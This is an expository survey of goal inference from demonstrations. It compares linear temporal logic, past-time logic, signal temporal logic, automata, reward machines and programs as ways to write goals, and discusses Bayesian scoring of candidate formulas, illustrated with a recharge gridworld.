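# Representing and inferring goals as temporal logic formulas and programs

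## Goals as formulas and programs: the background

Goal inference uses a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, a robot or software, and the observer may want to help it, copy it or judge its work. The observer needs a set of possible goals before observing anything, and the simplest such set is a list. For example, the list for a walker might contain the station and the library, and each turn the walker takes makes one of them more likely.

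The observer can instead define the candidate goals with a goal grammar, a finite set of rules for building goals, rather than a list. Every goal that the rules can build is a candidate. In much of this work, the goals are formulas of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about what happens over time, though they can also be automata or short programs. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates against the behaviour. Because there are infinitely many candidates and usually only a few demonstrations, the result depends heavily on the prior, the probability that the observer assigned to each goal before seeing the behaviour.

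A list of destinations leaves out much of what people want. The walker may need to reach the bank before the market (an order), fetch an umbrella if it rains (a condition), or stay off the main road throughout (a prohibition). The observer could add such goals to the list one at a time, but five errands have 120 possible orders, and ten streets give 1,024 possible sets of streets to avoid. The list will also miss goals that nobody thought of. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, scored a list of eight goals, made up of every combination of three rules. The demonstrator's real task was on the list and ranked first. If it had not been on the list, the probabilities would still have summed to one, and a wrong goal would have ranked first.

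### The recharge gridworld

Those eight goals concern a small world that Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, had introduced earlier. A robot moves north, south, east or west over a grid of tiles and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The task has three rules:

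- reach a yellow tile;
- never touch a red tile;
- after touching blue, touch brown before touching yellow.

In the 2019 version, the robot has ten time steps, and at each step there is a 1 in 32 chance that it slips and moves left regardless of the action it chose. One of the six demonstrations fails because the robot gets wet, keeps slipping, and runs out of time before it can dry off. The observer receives all six demonstrations without labels for success or failure.

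The drying rule is the awkward one because whether a step onto yellow is acceptable depends on where the robot has been. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already recharged while wet.

That memory is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known way of doing without a list. The observer assumes that the agent is roughly maximising some reward and looks for the reward function that best explains its behaviour. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Ng and Russell's work of 2000. Traditionally, the reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of the separate states along it.

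A sum over separate states cannot express "brown before yellow" unless the state itself records the relevant history. An engineer who knows the task can add a flag for "wet", but, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out, an observer still inferring the task does not know which flags to add. Recording the entire history instead makes the number of states grow exponentially with episode length.

A learned reward can fail even without the water. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the blue and brown tiles and learned a reward from the demonstrations, and the resulting robot avoided the lava and recharged. They then deleted one charging tile from the top left of the grid. With the same reward and the same discount factor (0.69, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value), the best path went through the lava. Other discount factors would have prevented this, but someone would have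 had to notice the fault and tune the number by hand. A goal that forbids the red lava tiles outright does not need this tuning.

Yes-or-no goals are awkward for tasks with no natural line between success and failure. To express "run as fast as possible" as such a goal, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues have to recast it as winning a race in which the runner may lose at any moment.

### From states to propositions and traces

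A robot's raw state might be a pair of coordinates and a battery reading, while its goal is about colours. Atomic propositions connect the two. Each is a yes-or-no fact about the world at one moment, such as "the robot is on a red tile". A labelling function takes a raw state and returns the propositions that are true in it. In the gridworld, it maps coordinates to a colour. On a real robot, it might use the positions of a plate and a fork to determine that "the fork is left of the plate" is true.

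Shah and colleagues assume that the observer has this function and all the propositions from the start. The observer is therefore still limited to a fixed list, but at the lower level of propositions. If no proposition represents noise, the observer cannot infer the goal of working quietly, no matter how rich the grammar is.

A trace is the record of one episode, step by step, either as states and actions or as the propositions true at each step. A robot that crosses a plain tile, a blue one, another plain one and a brown one, and ends on yellow, produces this trace:

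{ }, {blue}, { }, {brown}, {yellow}

A demonstration is a trace produced by someone trying to achieve the goal that the observer wants to infer, whether or not they succeed. A specification represents a goal as the set of traces that achieve it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fix the length of the traces and treat a specification as a function that returns 1 for a trace in the set and 0 for any other. Goals can then be combined by combining their sets. For example, the traces that achieve two tasks together are those in both sets.

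### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

A set of traces is tedious to write out by hand, and the usual shorthand, temporal logic, comes from software verification. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) deals with programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to stop, so their correctness cannot be defined as halting with the right output. Pnueli singled out two kinds of property. An invariance holds throughout the run; for example, two processes are never in their critical sections at once. An eventuality links two moments; for example, whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. The operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") came from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic that Vardi, in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, traces to Arthur Prior's work in the 1950s. "Next" and "until" were added to Pnueli's logic later.

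The result is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Pnueli was concerned with programs that run forever, but a robot's task ends, so this section uses the version of LTL for finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, is the standard reference. Any atomic proposition is a formula, and the operators build larger formulas from smaller ones. The meanings are as follows, where φ and ψ are any two formulas and the steps of a trace are numbered from 0 to the last step.

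| Formula | True at step i when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ (not) | φ is false at step i | The oven is not on |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ are both true at step i | The door is shut and the light is off |
| X φ (next) | there is a step i+1, and φ is true there | The very next stop is ours |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | The parcel arrives at some point |
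| G φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | The seat belt stays on for the whole drive |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at step i or some later step, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, that one | The lid stays on until the water boils |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The formula φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is short for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). F and G can also be written using other operators, since F φ is equivalent to "true U φ" and G φ is equivalent to ¬F¬φ. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) still defines F and G separately, for a browser game in which the player casts spells by making formulas true on a growing trace.

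The operator U is stricter than the English word "until". "Keep the lid on until the water boils" is good advice even if the gas runs out first, but the corresponding formula is false on any trace where the water never boils.

A first attempt at writing the drying rule as a formula is G(blue → (¬yellow U brown)), which means that at every step, if the robot is on blue, it stays off yellow until it reaches brown. Evaluation works from the inside out, with one row for each part of the formula.

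| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | plain | blue | plain | brown | yellow |
| ¬yellow | true | true | true | true | false |
| ¬yellow U brown | true | true | true | true | false |
| blue → (¬yellow U brown) | true | true | true | true | true |
| G(blue → (¬yellow U brown)) | true | true | true | true | true |

The "until" row is easiest to read from right to left. The entry at step 4 is false because the robot is not on brown then or later. The entry at step 3 is true because the robot is on brown, and the entries at steps 2, 1 and 0 are true because the robot stays off yellow until then. The "if" row is true at step 4 because the robot is not on blue. The bottom row is true at step 0, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the robot instead visits yellow at step 3 and brown at step 4, the "until" row is false at step 1, where the robot is on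 blue, so the formula is false.

But the first attempt is false for some episodes that break none of the three rules. If the robot recharges while dry, then steps into the water, and the episode ends there, the formula is false because U requires a later visit to brown. One fix is to allow for a robot that never returns to yellow: G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow)). Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid the problem by using operators that refer to the past. Their formula requires that, at every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not touched blue since it last touched brown.

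Formulas can also behave unexpectedly at the end of a finite trace. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, consider a delivery agent that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after any low-battery signal, which gives G(request → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge). A two-step trace with a low battery at its last step violates this formula whatever else it contains, because X requires a next step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that G F φ and F G φ both mean that φ is true at the last step when the trace is finite. On infinite traces, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever, and F G φ means that φ eventually becomes permanent.

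### An infinite space from a finite grammar

The rules for building formulas fit on a few lines, and they never run out. Take the four colours as propositions, three operators that apply to one formula (¬, F and G) and two that join a pair (∧ and U), and let the size of a formula be the number of propositions and operators in it. There are 4 formulas of size 1. Putting one of the three single operators in front of each gives 12 of size 2. A formula of size 3 is either a single operator in front of a formula of size 2, which gives 3 × 12 = 36, or two propositions joined by ∧ or U, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, and so there are 68. In general, with N(k) for the number of formulas of size k,

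N(k) = 3 N(k−1) + 2 [N(1) N(k−2) + N(2) N(k−3) + … + N(k−2) N(1)]

The next two counts are 396 and 2,564. By size 10 there are nearly 48 million.

The gridworld task, "Reach yellow and never touch red", is F yellow ∧ G ¬red, one of 17,292 formulas with six symbols. The first attempt at the drying rule, with its "if" written out using ¬ and ∧, has nine symbols, and there are more than six million other formulas of that size. Joining the two takes sixteen symbols, and there are on the order of ten trillion formulas of that length. An observer with this grammar doesn't need anyone to list the goal in advance, but has to find it among all the other formulas.

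Many of those formulas express the same goal. For example, F yellow, F F yellow and ¬G ¬yellow are true on exactly the same traces. A formula is one way of writing a goal, and its concept is the set of traces on which it is true. Putting two negations in front of a formula doesn't change its concept, so any concept that can be written as a formula can be written as infinitely many different ones. By contrast, the two versions of the drying rule look alike but have different concepts.

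A concept class is a collection of specifications that the observer is willing to consider. Formulas transfer to new environments better than the sets of paths they describe, although an observer could in principle work with the sets directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that the description "avoid lava" stays the same when the map changes, even though it then picks out a different set of paths.

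### Bayes' rule for goals

People were extracting temporal formulas from data before anyone attached probabilities to them. In specification mining, a program searches records of behaviour for properties that hold in them. Shah and colleagues describe one such tool, Texada, which takes a software log and a formula with blanks in it and returns every way of filling the blanks that makes the formula true of the log. This is useful to an engineer documenting a program, but less useful for finding out what somebody wanted, because many formulas are true of any short record, most of them by accident, and because a demonstrator's mistake can make the formula for the true goal false of the record.

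Bayes' rule addresses both difficulties. Write φ for a goal and D for the demonstrations. Then

P(φ | D) = P(D | φ) P(φ) / Σ P(D | φ′) P(φ′)

where the sum runs over every goal φ′ that the grammar can build. P(φ) is the prior. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of this behaviour if φ were the demonstrator's goal, and it depends on how the world works as well as on the goal: a robot on a slippery grid will sometimes fail at what it is trying to do. P(φ | D) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has taken the behaviour into account. In plain words, a goal gains support by being plausible to begin with and by making the observed behaviour probable, and the denominator only rescales the results so that they sum to one.

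An example with invented numbers shows how the prior and the likelihood interact. Suppose goal A is "reach yellow", with a prior of 0.02, and goal B is "reach yellow and never touch red", with a prior of 0.005. The robot takes a detour around the lava and recharges. Suppose this path has probability 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B. The probability is higher under B because fewer paths satisfy B, so each gets a larger share (the size principle). Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.002 for A and 0.0015 for B, so A is still ahead by 4 to 3. A second demonstration with the same likelihoods puts B ahead by 9 to 4. If the prior on B were ten times smaller, B would need four demonstrations to overtake A, and an observer who stopped at three would conclude that avoiding lava was not part of the robot's goal.

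An observer choosing among eight listed goals can give each a prior probability of one eighth. When a grammar generates infinitely many formulas, the observer can't treat them all equally, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. The observer therefore has to favour some formulas over others before seeing any behaviour.

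## Choosing the language in which goals are written

An observer needs a language for writing goals before it can put a prior on them. The language determines which goals the observer can infer and how long the formula for each goal is. Length matters because many priors favour short formulas.

The simplest language describes only how an episode should end. "The fork is left of the plate and the cup is on the saucer" is a logical condition on the final state, and it may be all an observer needs to describe the goal of someone laying a table. This language is too weak for the recharge gridworld, because a robot that walks through lava to a yellow tile ends in the same place as one that goes around the lava. An engineer could add the proposition "scorched" to the final state, but only after realising that lava matters. The other languages can express conditions on the route as well as the ending.

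| Language | What it can express | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the final state | How things should end up | No orders, and no prohibitions along the way | Tidying, assembly |
| LTL on finite traces | Orders, prohibitions, conditions | Cannot count modulo two; the equivalent automaton can be enormous | Rules about what must happen next or later |
| Past-time LTL | The same concepts as LTL | Some goals need much longer formulas | Rules about what must already have happened |
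| Signal temporal logic | Deadlines and margins on measured quantities | Someone must choose thresholds and time limits | Vehicles and robots with continuous sensors |
| Finite automata and reward machines | Counting modulo any fixed number; rewards that depend on history | Hard to read, and there are very many of them | Tasks in stages, reinforcement learning |
| Programs | Any score that a computer can calculate | No general test for whether two programs state the same goal | Games and other tasks with a score |

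### One goal in four languages

Take the full gridworld task: recharge, never touch lava, and after getting wet, dry off before recharging. In LTL on finite traces it is

F yellow ∧ G ¬red ∧ G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow))

Past-time LTL evaluates a formula at the last step of the trace and looks backwards. O φ ("once") means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. H φ ("historically") means that φ has been true at every step so far. φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that one. With these operators the task becomes

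O yellow ∧ H ¬red ∧ H((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown))

A finite automaton reads the trace one step at a time and changes state according to a table. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. This one needs five states and starts in the top row.

| Current state | Plain tile | Blue | Brown | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not charged | no change | wet, not charged | no change | dry, charged | failed |
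| Wet, not charged | no change | no change | dry, not charged | failed | failed |
| Dry, charged (accepting) | no change | wet, charged | no change | no change | failed |
| Wet, charged (accepting) | no change | no change | dry, charged | failed | failed |
| Failed | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also gives rewards. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) defines it as a finite set of internal states with rules for moving between them, where the reward for an action depends on both the internal state and the world. The table becomes a reward machine if the first move into a charged state gives a reward of 1, a move from a charged state to "failed" gives −1, and every other move gives 0. Without discounting, the rewards then total 1 for a successful episode and 0 for any other.

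A program can state the same goal and also grade how well the robot did:

```
def score(trace):
    wet, charged_at = False, None
    for step, tile in enumerate(trace):
        if tile == "red" or (tile == "yellow" and wet):
            return 0
        if tile == "blue":
            wet = True
        if tile == "brown":
            wet = False
        if tile == "yellow" and charged_at is None:
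            charged_at = step
    return 0 if charged_at is None else 1 / (1 + charged_at)
```

A robot that crosses water, dries off and recharges at step 4 scores 1/5, and one that recharges at step 2 scores 1/3. A trace scores above zero exactly when the two formulas and the automaton accept it.

### Looking forwards or backwards

Past-time and future-time LTL have the same expressive power on finite traces (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*), but a goal can be easier to write in one than in the other. For example, "We are at location 23 and have passed through location 12" is p23 ∧ O p12 in past-time LTL and F(p12 ∧ F(p23 ∧ last)) in future-time LTL, where "last" is true only at the final step.

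Past-time formulas also produce smaller automata than future-time formulas in the worst case. The truth of a past-time formula at one step depends only on the current propositions and on which of its parts were true one step earlier. An automaton therefore needs at most one state for each combination of true and false parts, or about 2ⁿ states for a formula of size n. For future-time formulas, the bound is about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. When n = 5, the two bounds are about 32 and four billion states. Real tasks can fall far below the bound, as in the table above, which has only five states. Still, getting the better guarantee requires writing the goal in past-time form from the start, because the best known method for translating between the two forms can make a formula triple-exponentially longer.

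Neither past-time nor future-time formulas are always shorter. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) uses goals like "at some later point, put everything back exactly as it was at the start". If n propositions describe the arrangement, the past-time formula for this goal grows in proportion to n, while every future-time formula grows exponentially. The future-time formula is shorter for the reverse goal, "finish with everything exactly as it was at some earlier point".

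Two observers who can represent the same goals may still disagree about which goal is likely. If both favour short formulas, the one using past-time LTL will consider "restore the starting arrangement" plausible, while the one using future-time LTL, which needs a much longer formula for that goal, will give it almost no probability.

### Counting modulo two

A hallway light is initially off, and a switch toggles it. If the observer's only proposition is "press", the goal of ending with the light off becomes pressing the switch an even number of times. An automaton can express this goal with two states, one for an even number of presses so far and one for an odd number, but no formula of LTL on finite traces can express it.

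If someone presses the switch at every step, traces differ only in length. A formula can use X to check how close the end is, but it contains only finitely many X's, so for every formula there is some length beyond which one more step doesn't change whether the formula is true. One more step always changes whether the length is even, so no formula is true exactly when the length is even.

According to De Giacomo and Vardi, LTL on finite traces has the same expressive power as first-order logic over the steps of the trace. It also matches star-free regular expressions, which build patterns with "or", "followed by" and "not", but without unrestricted repetition. Finite automata can express strictly more, because they match all regular expressions, including those with unrestricted repetition. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) describes an algorithm that decides whether any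 LTL formula expresses the same concept as a given automaton, and gives the even-length language as an example that no LTL formula can express.

Linear dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and Vardi adapted to finite traces, allows regular expressions inside formulas, so it can express regular properties that linear temporal logic cannot. For example, "the trace has even length" is written ⟨(true; true)\*⟩ end, which holds when moving forward two steps at a time leads exactly to the end. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete in both logics, so the added expressive power does not put this problem in a higher complexity class.

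How much the gap matters for goal inference depends on the length of the episodes and the propositions available to the observer. If no episode lasts longer than ten steps, LTL can list the cases one by one: no presses, exactly two, exactly four, and so on. The resulting formula is long, so a prior that favours short formulas will penalise it. If the observer has the proposition "the light is on", the goal becomes F(last ∧ ¬light), which requires no counting.

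An automaton cannot express "Put back as many books as you took out", because the goal requires a count with no upper bound and the automaton has finitely many states. A program can keep that count. None of these languages can express goals about what remains possible, such as "Always keep a way back to the charger", unless someone adds "there is a way back" as a proposition. De Giacomo and Vardi note that formulas over traces can require an action's precondition to be true whenever the action happens, but cannot require the action to be available, because a trace contains only what did happen.

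### Goals with degrees of success

A yes-or-no specification to recharge eventually gives the same value to a robot that recharges at step 2 and one that recharges at step 10. One remedy is to use several formulas. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) describes a reward as a list of pairs, each with a formula and the number that the agent receives when its trace satisfies that formula. Recharging might earn 1, and recharging within five steps a further 0.5, though a finite list can distinguish only finitely many grades.

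The basic statements of signal temporal logic (STL) are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "battery above 20 per cent". Its temporal operators carry time intervals, so F ("eventually") with the interval [0, 9] means "at some point in the next nine time units". A trace either satisfies or violates a formula, and it also has a robustness, which is roughly how far it is from the border between the two. For an inequality, robustness is the signed distance from the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval and "eventually" takes the largest. If the battery reads 60, 35 and 22, then "always above 20" has robustness 2, the margin at the worst moment. If the last reading is 15 instead, the robustness is −5.

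Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use these numbers to rank demonstrations. On a 6 by 6 grid, their formulas require reaching the goal cell within nine steps and staying at a distance of at least one from the nearest red cell throughout. One of their two demonstrations meets the deadline but breaks the distance rule by passing through red cells. The other satisfies both requirements. A person writes the formulas, and the algorithm learns a reward from the demonstrations and their scores, so it does not infer the goal itself.

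Puranic and colleagues score each demonstration with a weighted sum of the formulas' robustness values. This brings back the problem of choosing weights, since a wide margin on one requirement can make up for a small violation of another. They reduce this problem by separating hard requirements, such as staying inside the workspace, from soft ones, such as efficiency. They also give larger weights to requirements that others depend on, and end a training episode as soon as the robot breaks a hard requirement.

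A goal written as a program can grade behavior in any way its author likes, and it doesn't need thresholds or weights in a set form. However, while an algorithm can always determine whether two LTL formulas or two automata express the same goal, or whether one implies the other, no algorithm can do this for all programs.

### Rewards and memory

Goals can also be written as reward functions, which is the standard approach in reinforcement learning. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what Markov reward functions can express. In these functions, each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on the history. They considered three kinds of task, which were a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in every state), an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of trajectories.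 For each kind, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

One example is the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward ranks these four above all other policies.

To see why in a smaller example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and the task is to use a different door in each room. Only the policies left-then-right and right-then-left are acceptable. If a reward makes left-then-right optimal, then left must be a best choice in the first room and right in the second. If it also makes right-then-left optimal, then both doors are best choices in both rooms. Left-then-left is then optimal too, so the reward does not express the task.

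Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that their proof consists of counterexamples. For orderings of policies, that paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to exist.

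If the vocabulary includes the robot's moves, "always the same direction" is a simple formula, G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down. A reward can express it too if the state includes the direction of the first move, so the theorem does not show that logic can express things that rewards never can. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this argument in detail. It lists five axioms that preferences must satisfy to be expressible by a Markov reward, and shows that the two-door task violates one because the value of a door in the second room depends on what happened in the first. Follow-up work by Abel and others resolved the counterexample by constructing a suitable state.

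A standard way to build the larger state is to write the goal as a formula, turn the formula into an automaton, and pair every state of the world with every state of the automaton. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, do this for goals such as closing a door after opening it, or bringing coffee only when someone has asked for it. The reward is Markov again in the paired model because the automaton's state holds whatever the reward needs from the history (*Do It for HER*, 2026). Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, proved that when episodes have limited length, any history-dependent reward that takes finitely many values has a finite machine that reproduces it.

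The machine in Xu and colleagues' proof needs many states because it has a separate one for every step of every possible trajectory. In a gridworld with five kinds of tile and ten steps, there are about twelve million sequences of tiles, while the recharge task needs only five states. An observer who does not yet know the task has to infer those five states along with the reward. Brindise and colleagues note that even when the formula is known, building the automaton takes so much computation that practical examples tend to be simple, such as reaching one place while avoiding another.

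### Combining goals

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a numerical reward for a gridworld robot from three features of each position: lava, recharge tile, and whether the robot is wet. The robot walked into lava after someone deleted a charging tile, which shows what can happen when one number represents two requirements.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this failure. Suppose recharging gives a reward of 10, stepping on lava gives a reward of −2, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.69, as in the experiment. A charger three steps away by a safe path is worth 3.29. Another charger, also three steps away but with lava at the second step, is worth 2.33, so the robot takes the safe path. If the safe charger is removed and the next safe route takes seven steps, that route is worth only 0.74, so the robot goes through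 the lava. With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot would take the seven-step route, which would be worth 6.98 against 6.77 for the lava route. The reward gave the right behaviour on the first map only because a safe charger was close.

Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks, each of several environments has a Markov reward that expresses the task, but no single reward works in all of them. The lava case is milder, because better reward values would have fixed it. In both cases, correct behaviour on one map is weak evidence that a learned reward expresses the goal.

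With yes-or-no specifications, "and" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum. The lava route scores 1 for recharging and 0 for avoiding lava, so it scores 0 overall. The seven-step route scores 1 on both, so it scores 1 overall. This holds however far away the charger is, provided that the robot has time to get there. A trace that satisfies specifications joined by "and" satisfies each of them, so an engineer can learn them separately and join them later. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave their robot the rule about recharging and lava, and it inferred only the drying rule from demonstrations. They point out that existing methods for combining learned rewards guarantee only that the result is not much worse than optimal on each reward, and a slightly suboptimal path may still cross lava.

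Joining two requirements with "and" does not always keep the robot safe. If it cannot reach a charger before time runs out, every path scores 0, so the combined goal gives it no reason to stay out of the lava. Most people would still want it to avoid the lava. To get that behaviour, the designer has to rank the two requirements, which "and" does not do. If two specifications contradict each other, no trace satisfies both, but a computer can detect this before the robot moves. Adding two conflicting rewards produces some compromise without warning.

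### Templates

A full grammar contains many formulas that no one would mean, so a common approach is to allow only a few patterns. The usual ones are "always avoid a" (G ¬a), "eventually visit a" (F a), and "visit a and then b" (F(a ∧ F b)). The observer infers only which propositions to substitute for a and b. Shah and colleagues take this approach for tasks such as setting a table.

Templates greatly reduce the number of candidate formulas. If each of the four colours is something to avoid, something to visit or neither, there are 3⁴ = 81 goals, not counting constraints on the order of visits. The unrestricted grammar with the same colours has 17,292 formulas of size six alone. Each of the 81 goals expresses a different concept, so a prior over the templates doesn't give a goal extra weight just because there are many ways to write it.

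Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose a language in between. Each formula in their grammar applies a single "historically" or "once" to either a simple statement or an "if … then" between two simple statements. A simple statement involves at most two colours. After they removed the trivially false formulas, 930 specifications remained, including the drying rule and odd alternatives, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before entering lava.

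Templates also rule out some goals. None of "avoid", "visit" and "visit in order" can express the drying rule, which applies only if the robot gets wet. The exact formula used for a template matters too, since someone who goes to the market, then the bank, then the market again still satisfies F(bank ∧ F market). To forbid the first market visit, the template has to include ¬market U bank. An observer whose only ordering template is F(bank ∧ F market) cannot infer that going to the market first was a mistake.

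Templates make sense when the designer knows what kind of task people will demonstrate. Otherwise, they have the same weakness as a fixed list of goals.

### The vocabulary

The propositions still set the strictest limit on which goals can be expressed. If the only propositions are "holding the cup" and "at the table", a robot that spills tea on the way produces the same trace as one that doesn't, so no formula, automaton or program that works from the trace can distinguish the two. By contrast, adding the right proposition can remove a limit of the grammar, as "the light is on" does for counting presses.

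Adding propositions also increases the number of candidate formulas. Going from four colours to eight increases the number of size-six formulas in the unrestricted grammar more than fivefold, to 97,944. Some of the new formulas will fit the demonstrations by accident, and adding a proposition can change the prior probability of goals the language could already express.

Recent work tries to learn the vocabulary instead of having an engineer supply it. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network that takes a raw observation, such as a pair of coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image, and returns a probability for each of several unnamed symbols. Two tables give the transitions and rewards of an automaton that reads these symbols. Training adjusts the network and both tables until the automaton predicts the rewards the agent received. A temperature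 setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, making the result close to an ordinary automaton. The agent then uses the automaton's state as memory while it learns to act.

Dewidar and Umili tested this on tasks built from "visit", "visit in order" and "always avoid" templates. The method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent neural networks, a common form of learned memory, and its advantage was clearest on tasks with something to avoid. They suggest this is because breaking an "avoid" rule brings an immediate penalty, which makes it easy to tell which observation was responsible. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. However, they gave the system the correct number of symbols, which a real observer would not know. The system also learns from rewards, and an observer watching a demonstrator usually sees no rewards.

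*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine without observing rewards or labels. The observer knows how the environment works and how likely the agent is to take each action after each history of states. The method looks for pairs of histories that lead to the same place but are followed by different behaviour. In a gridworld example, a dry robot next to a charger steps onto it, while a wet robot on the same tile turns away to look for a brown tile. Since the robot's position is the same but its behaviour differs, the reward machine must be in a different internal state in each case. Each such pair becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for a labelling of the tiles and a machine that satisfy all the constraints.

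Shehab and colleagues proved that, given an upper limit on the size of the machine, histories up to a certain length are enough. That length is the number of world states times the square of the limit. For a grid of 64 tiles and a machine of at most five states, it is 1,600 steps. No one could demonstrate every history up to that length, which is one reason they also developed a version that requests extensions of particular histories. They assume exact knowledge of the agent's action probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate from a limited number of episodes.

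Even with perfect data, their method recovers the machine only up to equivalence, because several machines and labellings can explain the same behaviour. The solver returns one of the smallest. Its labels are numbers attached to individual tiles. It may give all the blue tiles label 2, but it cannot identify label 2 as water, and a tile on a new map has no label until someone assigns one.

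## Scoring a formula against demonstrations

Given a language of candidate goals and a few demonstrations, the observer has to work out how probable the demonstrations would be under each candidate (the likelihood). The simplest score, whether the demonstrations satisfy the formula, does not work by itself.

### Why fit is not enough

The formula "true" accepts every trace, so it fits any set of demonstrations perfectly but gives no information about the goal. At the other extreme, a formula that spells out the observed traces step by step and accepts nothing else also fits perfectly, but it implies that the demonstrator wanted to make exactly those moves.

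Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, describe how both problems arise when a program learns automata from successful examples alone. If the program looks for the smallest automaton that fits the examples, it finds a one-state machine that accepts everything, and if it looks for the one that accepts the fewest traces, it finds one that accepts only the examples. Building on work by Avellaneda and Petrenko, they have the user set a maximum number of states. The program then looks for an automaton within that limit that fits the examples, and it rejects a candidate if another such automaton accepts only some of the traces the candidate accepts and no others.

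The result then depends largely on the state limit. Suppose the only example is a robot that crosses a plain tile, a blue one, another plain one and a brown one, and ends on yellow. With a limit of one state, the program returns "true". With a limit of seven, it returns a machine that accepts only this trace, using six states to follow it and one for everything else. The recharge task needs five states, so the user would have to guess a limit close to five, and even then another five-state machine might accept fewer traces. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still subject to Gold's 1967 result that automata and temporal formulas cannot, in general, be identified exactly from positive examples alone.

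Adding failed traces doesn't remove the problem. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) gives a trivial method that always works, which is to find a separating formula for each pair of a success and a failure, then combine these formulas with "and" and "or". Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, regard such a solution as overfitting. They look for the smallest formula that separates the two sets, with no preference among formulas of equal size.

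A preference for small formulas is a crude prior. An observer who has a model of how the demonstrations were produced can rely less on this prior and more on the likelihood to choose between formulas.

### A fixed noise rate

The simplest such model assumes that any trace violates the goal with a small fixed probability. In *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) set the likelihood of a trace that should satisfy the formula to 1 − α if it does and α if it does not, with α = 0.01 in their experiments. One mistake then makes a goal less probable without ruling it out.

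This is not enough when every trace is an attempt at the goal. Suppose that five of six demonstrations satisfy the true goal and one fails. The true goal's likelihood is 0.99⁵ × 0.01, or about 0.0095, while that of the empty goal, "true", is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The empty goal's likelihood is 99 times higher, and a prior that favours short formulas widens the gap. Kim and colleagues avoid this by also using traces that should violate the formula.

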